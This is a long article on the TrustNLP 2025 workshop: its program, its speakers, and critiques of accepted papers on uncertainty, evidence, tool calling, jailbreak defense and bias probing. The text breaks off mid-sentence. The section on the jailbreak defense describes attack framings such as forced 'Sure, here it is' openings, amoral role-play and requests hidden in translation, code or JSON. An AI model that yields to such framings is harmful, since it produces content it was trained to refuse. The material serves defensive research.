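# TrustNLP 2025: the fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, its program and research directions

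## The call for papers, the selection and the invited speakers

The Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP) is a yearly research meeting about how far people can rely on software that processes human language. Natural language processing (NLP) includes translation, search and summarizing, but since 2023 the workshop has dealt mostly with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The workshop was first held in 2021, and the fifth edition took place on Saturday 3 May 2025 in Albuquerque, New Mexico, alongside NAACL 2025, the annual conference of the Americas chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The chapter had recently changed its name from the "North American Chapter" to the "Nations of the Americas Chapter", which kept the abbreviation NAACL.

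An ACL workshop is a one- or two-day meeting with its own subject, organizers and usually volume of papers, most often attached to one of the association's conferences. A group of researchers proposes it in a document of at most four pages. NAACL's *Joint Call for Workshops Proposals* makes that group responsible for most of the work, including publicity, reviewing and delivering the proceedings on time. Under its terms, the conference waives one invited speaker's registration fee and gives no other financial support. ACL's *Workshop Chair Handbook* requires workshops to finance themselves and assigns any profit to ACL unless one of the association's special interest groups runs the workshop.

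According to ACL's *2025 *CL Workshops*, the chairs received 139 workshop proposals for 77 places at three conferences, and turned down many they thought good because the venues had no more rooms. NAACL was the first choice of only 14.6% of proposals, against 68.4% for ACL in Vienna; the chairs say the earliest conference of the cycle is always the least popular. They also tried to keep room for long-running workshops, which may have helped TrustNLP in its fifth year.

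### What "trustworthy" covers

The organizers have never had a single definition of trust. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) comes closest to one. It reviews six editions of the workshop and sorts the papers by six "trust dimensions": fairness, robustness, privacy, ethics and safety, truthfulness, and explainability. Most of the list is adapted from two existing benchmarks, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. Gupta and colleagues added explainability because so many of the workshop's early papers were about it. The list therefore describes what researchers work on under the heading of trust and doesn't follow from a theory of it. Gupta and colleagues, who include several of the 2025 organizers, say the field still lacks a framework connecting the six dimensions.

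The call for papers on TrustNLP's website, *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2025), listed eleven topics. Two concerned whether output is correct: faithful generation, and hallucination (model output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact) together with misinformation. Robustness was a separate topic from attacks and defenses, which included backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) and red teaming (deliberately testing a model for harmful or unsafe behavior). Privacy and data leakage formed another topic, and explainability was also listed separately.

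Four more topics are about how models treat people. One combines fairness, alignment (fitting a model's behavior to what people want) and methods for finding out what people prefer. The other three are toxic language, bias in multimodal models (which handle images, sound or video as well as text), and culturally aware and inclusive models. The remaining topic, industry applications, is about where models are used. The topics overlap, so a paper on a chatbot that insults one religious group only in Hindi could go under at least three of them.

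The papers were just as varied, as the abstracts in ACL's *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP (TrustNLP 2025)* (2025) show. Vipula Rawte and colleagues collected the answers that election offices in all 50 US states publish to voters' frequently asked questions, and scored the quality of this official information rather than of chatbot output. By their measure for voters, 12% of states led and 8% lagged. Rawte and another group of colleagues had ten models generate videos from written captions and labeled 3,782 of the videos by type of hallucination, such as a subject that vanishes partway through. Their best automatic classifier assigned the right type only 34.5% of the time. Ryan Pavlich and colleagues built a set of 10,985 questions about the sensors and network traffic of a smart building, each paired with a database query. They found that models of the time, such as GPT-3.5,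 struggled to judge whether the traffic a query returned was malicious.

### The routes in

Direct submission through the OpenReview website was the obvious route for most authors. They sent an anonymous manuscript of eight pages, or four for a short paper. Members of the program committee reviewed it double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The organizers asked for a section on limitations and a statement of broader impact. They moved the deadline from 30 January to 7 February and promised decisions by 1 March, so reviewers had about three weeks.

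The fast track took papers that already had reviews from the ACL, EMNLP or EACL conferences, or from ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing service. A paper qualified if its average score was above 2.5 for either soundness or excitement. Authors attached the old reviews and a short summary of their revisions. The fast-track deadline was 20 February, nine days before the decisions, which left little time to do more than read the reviews and check the changes.

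Both routes could lead to an archival paper, meaning one published in the official proceedings. Authors could also choose a non-archival option, which let them present work at the workshop without publishing it in the proceedings. This option exists because ACL does not let workshops publish papers that have appeared or will appear elsewhere, and authors with a paper at another venue may still want to discuss it with this audience. TrustNLP opened it to work under review elsewhere and to papers in the Findings of NAACL 2025, the conference's companion volume. Authors could wait for their reviews before choosing between archival and non-archival.

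The organizers received 66 submissions and accepted 45 (68%), according to the introduction to ACL's *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025). The introduction gives the number of these papers in the proceedings as 37, but the table of contents and the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive, both list 38. The figure of 38 is more reliable, and the introduction's count probably comes from a late draft. The other seven accepted papers are not in the volume.

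The introduction does not break down the 68% acceptance rate by submission route. Any fast-track papers among the 66 submissions had already met a standard in review elsewhere, so the rate for manuscripts that nobody had reviewed before could be well below 68%. The workload suggests that the workshop relied on some outside reviews. The proceedings list 45 reviewers, and NAACL's guidance to organizers was three reviews per paper and at most three papers per reviewer. Under that guidance, 45 reviewers can cover 45 papers. Three new reviews for each of the 66 submissions would have required an average of 4.4 papers per reviewer.

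### The day in Albuquerque

NAACL scheduled TrustNLP from 09:00 to 17:30 in the San Miguel room, in parallel with ten other workshops. The workshop consisted of three keynote talks, an industry panel, a session of oral presentations and a poster session. Its website gives the date as "Friday May 3-4". The weekday is wrong, and the dates cover both days of NAACL's workshop program. Privacy researchers could also attend the Sixth Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing on the Sunday.

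Amazon and Capital One, the American bank, sponsored the workshop, which had to cover its own costs and had three invited speakers. Six of the twelve program chairs listed in the proceedings had an Amazon affiliation, some of them alongside a university post. These ties are relevant because the call for papers invited "industry applications", though there is no sign in the selection figures that they favored anyone.

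Neither the workshop's website nor the proceedings lists the titles of the three keynotes, the names of the panelists or any paper award. For the 2022 edition, Amazon Science's *Workshops on trustworthy NLP help build community* reported both the panel discussion and the best-paper award. NAACL (2025) announced that recordings from the first day of workshops were available on Underline, the conference's video platform, but only registered participants have access. Underline (2025) has public pages for individual TrustNLP papers, but these have no information about the keynotes. The account below therefore covers the speakers' research from around that time, not what they said in Albuquerque.

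### Mor Geva and the KEEN probe

Mor Geva is an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University and a research scientist at Google who studies the inner workings of language models. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) asked whether one can estimate a language model's knowledge of a person, place or thing before it generates any text. The usual way is to ask the model many questions and grade its answers, but their method, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), needs only the name of the person, place or thing.

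KEEN is a probe: a small model trained to read information from the internal activations of a larger one. Gottesman and Geva put the name into a neutral sentence, such as "This document describes Napoleon", and run the language model on it. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word fragment. They take the hidden states at the last fragment of the name from three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way up the stack, because earlier studies had found that facts about a subject are easier to extract there. They rescale each number to lie between 0 and 1 across all subjects and average the three lists into one vector, z. The probe's estimate is then

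f(z) = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of weights, one for each entry of z, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights that make the squared difference between f(z) and a target as small as possible. For question answering, the target is the model's accuracy on n questions about the subject,

y = (1/n) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

where âᵢ is the model's answer to question i, aᵢ is the right answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For longer text, the target is the share of claims in a model-written biography that the subject's Wikipedia page supports.

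They took 3,472 subjects from an existing question set, PopQA, with about five questions for each, and kept a fifth of the subjects for testing. They used open models released between 2019 and 2023: GPT-2 XL, two sizes each of Pythia and LLaMA 2, and Vicuna 13B. On subjects the probe had not seen, its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page, an easily obtained proxy for fame, correlated with accuracy at 0.25 to 0.32. A probe trained on questions also worked on biographies, with correlations of about 0.6.

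Correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 are respectable for one vector of weights, but they account for only a third to just under half of the variation between subjects. KEEN's margin over rival probes is also modest. A probe of the same form that reads the output of the model's last attention sublayer, the part that moves information between words, scored only 0.04 to 0.08 lower on questions. On biographies by Vicuna 13B, KEEN reached 0.66, against 0.65 for both the attention probe and a better-scaled measure of popularity that Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote. KEEN also tends to score obscure subjects too high and well-known ones too low.

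The most interesting experiment involves fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new text. LLaMA 2 7B was fine-tuned on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, its accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18, as one would hope. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. Among 85 subjects selected because they showed this gap, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

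That looks like a failure of the probe, so Gottesman and Geva checked whether the model had lost the knowledge. They copied the hidden states for the subject's name from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, skipping most of the later layers, and asked the questions again. On average, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The facts were still in the model, and the later layers were suppressing them.

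The result supports the claim that KEEN measures what a model has stored. It also weakens the case for one of its proposed uses, deciding in advance when a model should decline to answer or look something up, because after fine-tuning the score can stay high while the answers get worse. Retraining the probe after each change to the model might help, though the experiment used the old one by design.

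The probe has simpler limits too. A score of 55% for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Some questions have no named subject, such as Gottesman and Geva's example of how exercise influences mental health. Because the probe reads hidden states, outsiders cannot use it on a model that its owner offers only through a chat window.

### Eric Wallace and Niloofar Mireshghallah

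Eric Wallace was a research scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the only one of the three speakers without a university post. He did his PhD work at the University of California, Berkeley, and TrustNLP describes his subject as the theory and practice of building trustworthy, secure and private machine learning models. Security belongs with the call's topics on attacks and robustness because it concerns how a model behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail, rather than how it behaves with typical users. His biography names no particular project, so less detail is available about his work than about that of the other two.

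Niloofar Mireshghallah, then a postdoctoral scholar at the University of Washington, works on privacy. Mireshghallah's website lists the TrustNLP talk in May 2025 without a title, although nearly all the talks listed around it have one. Two other talks that year were on subjects that would have suited the workshop. One, at Stanford in January, was about privacy, copyright and data integrity, and the other, at a machine learning workshop in July, was about what it means for an AI agent to preserve privacy.

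Mireshghallah is dissatisfied with the standard privacy tools. The best known, differential privacy, adds calibrated noise during training so that no single person's data can affect the result very much. The guarantee is mathematical, but she argues that for text it often misses what people care about, and that the noise wipes out rare phrasings and the patterns of minorities. She also finds it inadequate to redact names and numbers by a checklist. She works instead with contextual integrity, a theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting it came from. For example, a patient can appropriately discuss a diagnosis with a doctor, but passing the same words to an insurer, who might raise the premium, breaks the expectations under which the patient spoke.

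This makes privacy a matter of judgment about who is listening and why, which can be tested in a model. In 2023 Mireshghallah and colleagues released ConfAIde, which she describes as the first benchmark of whether LLMs respect such norms. It tests whether a model reveals information during use that it should have withheld, whereas membership inference tests check whether a given person's data was in the model's training set. A model could therefore leak nothing from its training data and still do badly on ConfAIde.

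A later benchmark, CIMemories, extends the test to assistants with persistent memory, which carry what a user told them from one conversation into the next. Mireshghallah reports that violations occurred 0.1% of the time on single tasks, and that the figure was 25.1% with repeated sampling and violations added up over many interactions. The second figure is cumulative, so it does not mean that a quarter of all replies leak. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of giving away a certain fact, the chance of at least one leak in n replies would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 25% at about 290 replies. Real replies are not independent, so this only illustrates the scale, but a person who uses an assistant every day could reach that number within a few months. The same assistant would get an almost perfect score on a safety test that checks one reply at a time.

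## Four accepted papers on whether an answer or action can be relied on

Repeated sampling exposed the rare leaks that Mireshghallah counted, and it can also help a user judge a single answer. The user asks a model the same question, say, ten times, with some randomness in its word choice, and checks how much the answers agree. Some uncertainty quantification methods use this agreement to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. They bear on truthfulness, the most common theme among the 2025 papers, and unlike Geva's KEEN probe, many of them don't need access to a model's hidden states.

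The usual measure of disagreement is entropy. If answer a makes up a share p(a) of the samples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where the sum runs over the distinct answers. H is 0 when all the samples agree and grows as they scatter. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

In an invented example, a user asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened. The model answers 1931 five times, 1932 three times and 1937 twice. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats. If it had answered 1931 nine times and 1932 once, the entropy would be about 0.33. But if the bridge opened in 1937, all ten of those answers are wrong, even though their lower entropy suggests they are more reliable. Entropy measures agreement, and a model that picked up a common error in training will repeat it consistently. High entropy can also mislead, because a question with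 two good answers will split the samples even if the model has both right.

### Ambiguous questions

In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) studied questions with more than one good answer. Their example is "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?" A system that has one passage about Dami Im's 2016 Eurovision song and another about Simon & Garfunkel's 1966 album should ask which the user means. Asking the model directly whether a question needs clarifying works badly. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, was right about half the time.

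Their method uses the answers instead. They give the model six worked examples and prompt it to list every plausible answer in the passages. They repeat this ten times, group matching answers and count them. A random forest, a vote among many small decision trees, then uses the counts to estimate how likely the question is to be ambiguous.

The forest's inputs are yes-or-no features, not the answers themselves. Each feature records whether the entropy is above a threshold (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9) when calculated over all the answers, only those that occur more than once, or only those that occur more than twice. Leaving out rare answers should remove many of the model's occasional mistakes, so that the remaining disagreement comes from the question.

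Six examples are too few to train a forest, so Shi and colleagues made more training cases from them. For each case, they held out one example as the input, gave the model some of the others in shuffled order as worked examples, and ran it again. On ASQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 53.0% with 72 of these cases to 64.6% with 720.

They tested on 638 questions from ASQA, 521 about financial tables from PACIFIC, and 250 about short narratives from Abg-CoQA. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method correctly labeled as ambiguous or clear. The last row is calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy, which together imply how many questions in each set are ambiguous.

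| Method | ASQA | PACIFIC | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama 2 70B directly | 50.8 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Entropy threshold on its answers | 61.6 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Random forest on its answers | 64.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 |
| RoBERTa, a smaller model, trained on the full labeled set | 73.1 | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| Giving every question the commoner label | about 58 | about 63 | about 52 |

The result on Abg-CoQA is strong. On PACIFIC, the forest does slightly worse than labeling every question clear, though a detector that never flags anything would be useless. The forest's lead over a plain entropy threshold on PACIFIC is small and well within the variation between runs.

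The ASQA scores depend on the passages that the dataset supplies. When Shi and colleagues instead used the top three passages from a Wikipedia search, accuracy fell to 58.6%, about what one would get by calling every question ambiguous. The search is a likely cause, because it found the needed passages only about a third of the time for questions with several answers, and the model cannot list an answer that is missing from its passages.

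Shi and colleagues say their method reduces false alarms from 32.1% with the entropy threshold to 25.4%, while missed ambiguities rise from 7.0% to 10.1%. For each method, the two rates add up to the total error rate, so they must be shares of all questions. Only about 42% of ASQA questions are clear, so their method still flags roughly six in ten of those as ambiguous. A chatbot built on it would often ask for unnecessary clarification.

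The paper's other aim is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. An answer's confidence is its share of the samples multiplied by the forest's probability that the question is clear. To measure calibration, Shi and colleagues group predictions by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. On ASQA the average gap was 10.2 percentage points, half that of the next best method. On PACIFIC it was 8.7, against 9.2. Despite this calibration, the system handled only 66% of questions properly even on the half of ASQA where its confidence was highest.

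Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that can already answer the questions. Listing every answer several times is also slow, and they leave out the next step, writing the clarifying question.

Other work supports separating ambiguity from ignorance. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that repetition among sampled answers was a more reliable guide to when a model should answer than the model's own probabilities or self-checks. But in *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty estimators that do well on clear questions perform almost randomly on ambiguous ones. In June 2026, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* reported the same weakness in six uncertainty measures, and predicted errors better by adding information about ambiguity.

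### How much randomness to allow

All of these methods depend on a setting called temperature. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the probability of choosing token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose one token scores 2 points higher than another. It is about 7 times as likely at T = 1, 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, and nearly 500 million times as likely at T = 0.1. At a very low temperature the model will usually give the same answer ten times whether it is right or wrong. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, did not expect sampling methods to work there at all. At a high temperature, some of the disagreement is just noise.

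No single intermediate temperature suits every case. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, found that one uncertainty method worked best with Falcon-40B at 0.6 on trivia questions and at 0.3 on arithmetic problems. With the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it worked best on the same trivia at 1.0. Results also don't follow a simple trend as temperature rises. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the gap in accuracy between reasoning whose entropy changed steadily in one direction and other reasoning. The gap was 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0.

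Developers can search for the best temperature with labeled questions, but they have to repeat the search for every new model and type of question. Cecere and colleagues propose using several temperatures instead. They take evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 1.0, one for each sample they want. For five samples, these are 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. They generate one answer at each temperature and pass all the answers to an existing uncertainty method. Each temperature is used exactly once and only the order is random, although the name "Monte Carlo" suggests random draws.

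The experiments used four open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, two on general knowledge, one on arithmetic and one on biology. One commercial model grouped answers by meaning, and another judged whether a separate, low-temperature answer was right. The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

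Cecere and colleagues compared their scores with those of an "oracle", the fixed temperature that does best on the test questions. Nobody could know this temperature in advance. Across 68 combinations of model, question set and uncertainty method, mixed temperatures fell 3.8% short of the oracle on average. A fixed temperature that had done well on other models and question sets fell 5.3% short, and a random fixed temperature fell 5.9% short. Mixing beat the well-chosen fixed temperature in 63% of the combinations.

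These averages understate how well mixed temperatures work for four of the five uncertainty methods, because they include a fifth, P(True), for which mixing usually made results worse. P(True) has the model look at its own candidate answers and give the probability that one of them is true. With mixed temperatures it did worse than with a random fixed temperature in 10 of 12 combinations, and its average shortfall was 9.2%, compared with 6.5% for the fixed temperature. For the other four methods, which use entropy or count distinct meanings, the shortfall was 2.6% with mixed temperatures and 5.7% with a random fixed one.

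Cecere and colleagues claim "statistical parity" with the oracle because they found no significant difference at the 95% confidence level, which is weaker than showing equal performance. With Mistral 7B on trivia, for example, an entropy method scored 0.754 with mixed temperatures and 0.824 with the oracle. The paper lists larger models and other sampling settings as future work.

### Enough evidence and no more

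Outside evidence can catch an error that a model repeats in every sample, which checking whether the samples agree would miss. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is about how to choose that evidence when no single sentence is enough to verify a claim.

In another invented example, the claim is "Brandt was born in Graz and studied physics". Sentence A gives her birthplace, B gives her degree, and C says that she grew up in Graz, the city of her birth. A and B together support the whole claim, and so do B and C. All three together also support it, but either A or C is redundant. A and C both give her birthplace, but neither mentions her degree.

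A minimal evidence group is a set of as few sentences as possible that together fully support the claim. Finding one is hard because the number of combinations grows rapidly. Just 20 candidate sentences can be combined in more than a million ways. Li and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The algorithm first uses a language model to label each sentence as fully supporting, partially supporting or not supporting the claim. If any sentence is enough alone, the search stops. Otherwise the algorithm combines partially supporting sentences into pairs, skips pairs that the model judges redundant, and tests the rest. If no pair is enough, it tries groups of three, and so on up to a set limit. Because it stops at the first size that works, it will miss other lines of evidence that need more sentences.

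Li and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L and adapted two existing datasets, with 528 claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) and 268 from biomedical research (SciFact). All the methods they compared started from the same candidate sentences, so the test covers only how well each method selects evidence after a search has found it. The group of sentences their method chose exactly matched a group chosen by human annotators for 64.0% of the Wikipedia claims and 59.1% of the biomedical ones. Asking the model to pick the group in one step gave 45.6% and 24.3%, and the paper's headline gains of 18.4 and 34.8 percentage points are over this baseline.

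Conventional verification, which judges each sentence separately and then combines all the partially supporting ones, is a tougher comparison. Its figures were 56.8% and 47.9%, so the new method gains 7 and 11 points. Conventional verification finds more of the sentences that annotators chose, though. Li and colleagues' method scores higher on both datasets when precision (how much of the selected evidence belongs) counts more than recall (how much of the right evidence the method finds), as it does in the score they use. If the two count equally, their figures for the biomedical claims give about 0.45 for the new method and 0.48 for conventional verification with redundant sentences removed.

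Whether that is a defect depends on how the evidence is used. A person checking a claim may need only one complete argument, and short evidence is easier to read. On the Wikipedia claims, the groups averaged 40 words, compared with 85 for evidence from conventional verification, and a model could reconstruct the original claim about equally well from either.

Li and colleagues say their method's worst-case running time is too long for a live product and suggest using the method to build datasets. They ignore evidence that contradicts a claim. The human annotations are an imperfect standard because annotators tend to include extra sentences for context and seldom find every valid group. The method checks only whether the sentences support the claim, so false sentences can make a false claim look well supported.

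### Reworded requests and similar tools

A model that operates other software can take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer. In function calling, the model receives a request and a list of tools, chooses a tool, and fills in the values to pass to it. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) tested whether models still do this correctly after two changes that developers can't easily control.

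They started from 200 cases in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test. For the first change, a language model reworded each request while keeping its meaning, and one of the researchers checked 50 of the results. For the second, they kept the original request and added tools for related tasks. One model wrote similar requests, another wrote a tool for each, and a filter removed tools that duplicated the originals. This raised the average number of tools per case from 2.7 to 5.6.

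Rewording the requests lowered the nine models' scores by 8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 19% (IBM's small Granite 3.1). Much of that drop came from the scoring. In one case, the rewording changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL" in a request for the humidity there, and the models used "Miami, FL" in their calls. The answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so correct calls counted as errors. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor trace 70–90% of the errors on reworded requests to mismatched values and conclude that flaws in the test caused most of the failures.

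Rewording could have no real effect on the failure rate. Llama 3.1 70B failed 3.5% of the original requests and 17.5% of the reworded ones, but if all the mismatches were harmless, only 1.8–5.3% of the reworded requests would be real failures. Some mismatches probably are real failures, though. The researchers left the obvious remedy, scoring by meaning, for later work.

Adding tools had a smaller effect, 1–8%, but the scoring is less likely to explain the errors. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a new tool that returns the whole league table instead of the one that looks up a team. These percentages represent few cases, since the test had only 200. Qwen2.5-72B lost two and Granite fifteen. The published percentages for Claude 3.5 Haiku don't match its scores, which are identical to GPT-4o mini's, so that row probably contains a copying error.

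Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's paper tests one call at a time, and checks how the model wrote the call without running it. But Gupta and colleagues cite it for safety guarantees covering an agent's whole series of actions. The paper lists its use of a single dataset and the slow process of generating new tools as limitations.

### Guessing and tool use in 2026

The models in these papers are now old, but current ones still guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In the April 2026 standings in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro came third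 with 25%.

More accurate models can still give wrong answers when they should refuse. The best accuracy on the test rose from 57% in the April standings to 67% in September, when Claude Fable 5.1 led. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, and Fable 5.1 scored 43. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 24% of its answers were wrong, which is nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Grok 4.20's rate was 17%, and a gap that wide suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how companies train their models. The lowest hallucination rate in the September standings, 1%, belonged to the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a rate of zero by refusing every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

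Scoring rules can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, guessing has a higher expected score than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). A test that counts only right answers sets c at 0, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. The threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 80% when c = 4. A high c makes sense for a tool that can send money or delete files, but a system needs calibrated confidence to act on the threshold.

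Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, apply this reasoning to function calling. They argue that current metrics encourage models to make a call even when the right one is uncertain, and they propose a metric that accounts for the harm from wrong calls. They also train a small filter that estimates the model's uncertainty and blocks doubtful calls without changing the model.

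Such a filter would make models miss more of the tool calls they need, and they already miss many. On *MultiCAT-Bench*, a set of 3,789 tool-use cases, ten models named only about 81% of the tools they needed, though 99.8% of the tools they did name were correct. Blocking more calls on that benchmark could easily do more harm than good, but the balance would be different where a wrong call has serious consequences.

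Voice assistants can also mishear the request. *BFCL Audio*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds noise, accents and stumbles to about 6,200 spoken tasks. Noise lowered even the best system's score by about 10%, and the worst errors gave no obvious sign of failure, such as booking a flight to Boston for a user who said Austin. A filter that looks for uncertainty in the choice of call may let that booking through, because the call matches the request as the system heard it.

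## Four accepted papers on safety, bias and privacy

Like a filter that blocks doubtful tool calls, the defense in *Break the Breakout* (Kim and Cho, 2025) works without changing the underlying model, but it targets harmful replies. It defends against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks tell the model to begin with "Sure, here it is", some ask it to play an amoral character, and others hide the request in a translation or coding task. ACL's proceedings also include several papers on new attacks and automated red teaming.

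### A model that rewrites its own replies

The model first answers as usual, and a separate classifier scores the reply for harm. If the score is too high, the model gets the request and its reply back and writes a paragraph about what is wrong with the reply. It uses this criticism to write a new version, which should decline, explain the risks and suggest a harmless alternative. The classifier scores the new version, and the cycle repeats until a reply passes or the rounds run out. Models with little safety training sometimes failed to identify the harm, so Kim and Cho began the criticism for them with the words "The problem with this response is that".

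They collected 619 jailbreak prompts and ran each at least four times, which produced 2,623 replies per model. The three open models all date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 Chat had safety training, while Starling and Zephyr had little. Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) had released the main results in a preprint of the same title 15 months before the workshop.

The rival defenses also need no retraining. In-Context Defense puts sample refusals in the prompt, Self-Reminder adds an instruction to be responsible, and SmoothLLM runs the model on ten slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier labeled harmful.

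| Defense | Starling | Zephyr | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 79.7 | 11.9 |
| In-Context Defense | 55.0 | 63.3 | 0.6 |
| Self-Reminder | 48.8 | 64.4 | 2.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 47.9 | 48.7 | 10.4 |
| Rewriting, one round | 2.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting, ten rounds | 0.4 | 1.4 | not needed |
| Rewriting with JSON, one round | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting with JSON, ten rounds | 0.2 | 0.1 | not needed |

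Most failures happened in the rewriting step. The criticism was correct, but the jailbreak was still in the prompt, and the model followed it again. To fix this, Kim and Cho put the request and the reply into JSON, a common data format, so that the model would treat them as material to work on. Attackers also put harmful requests into JSON to disguise them.

Each round adds two pieces of writing, the criticism and the new reply. Most harmful replies pass after one round, so the average calculated from the published rates is about 2.8 pieces of writing per attack on Zephyr with a limit of four rounds, compared with ten for SmoothLLM. Rounds after the fourth would add little improvement. A harmless request normally needs only the classifier's check, but the user must wait for it before seeing any of the reply. *SelfDefend* (2025) lists negligible delay among the requirements for a practical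 defense.

The main weakness is that the same classifier starts the rewriting, stops it and grades the result. It was about 95.6% accurate on a standard set of examples, so its error rate is far larger than the 0.1% of replies it still labeled harmful at the end. Rewriting until the classifier labels a reply harmless also favors replies it mislabels. The fall from 80% to a few percent is probably too large for these errors to explain, but the difference between 1.4% and 0.1% means little. Replies also stopped at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so any harmful text that would have come later was not counted.

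Kim and Cho asked three people to compare the helpfulness of replies, but the raters agreed so little that the results were unusable. An automated scorer rated Zephyr's rewrites as more helpful than the safe replies it gave without a defense, and Starling's as less helpful, but the rewrites and the safe replies answered different prompts. All the prompts were attacks, so the experiments didn't measure how often the defense would make a good answer to an ordinary question worse. The paper lists the single model size, the generation settings and the computation needed for extra rounds among its limitations.

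Another paper in the same proceedings supports part of the result. Guangliang Liu and colleagues found that a model with only 3.8 billion parameters could correct its own stereotyped output well if it had proper safety training. Models of every size did badly when given unethical instructions, which fits the failures that Kim and Cho saw before they added JSON.

Real attackers also adapt. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tests a defense against attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt. The defense learns during use. It beat five existing defenses on three models and also improved answers to harmless requests. Kim and Cho used a fixed set of attacks, so their figures are weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying.

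### Gender information inside a model

Rewriting changes what the user sees but leaves the model's knowledge in place. Similarly, bias can be reduced in a model's outputs and remain in its internal representations, or hidden states. Output bias is a tendency in the text or decisions a model produces, such as choosing "he" for every surgeon. Bias in the hidden states may or may not affect a particular output. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) tested whether methods that reduce bias in outputs also remove gender information from the hidden states.

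They studied encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings, which turn text into numbers that a search engine or classifier can use. A recruitment site might rank résumés by comparing these numbers, so gender information in them could affect the ranking even though the model doesn't generate any text.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's method, like Geva's KEEN, is a probe. It predicts a person's gender from a model's hidden states for their biography, using 396,347 English biographies labeled by gender and occupation. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may do almost as well on the hidden states of an untrained model. They therefore use minimum description length probing, which measures how easily the probe learns.

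Imagine a sender who wants to transmit the gender labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. The sender transmits a first block of labels at that price, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe then predicts the next block, and a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and move on to the next block. The total length is

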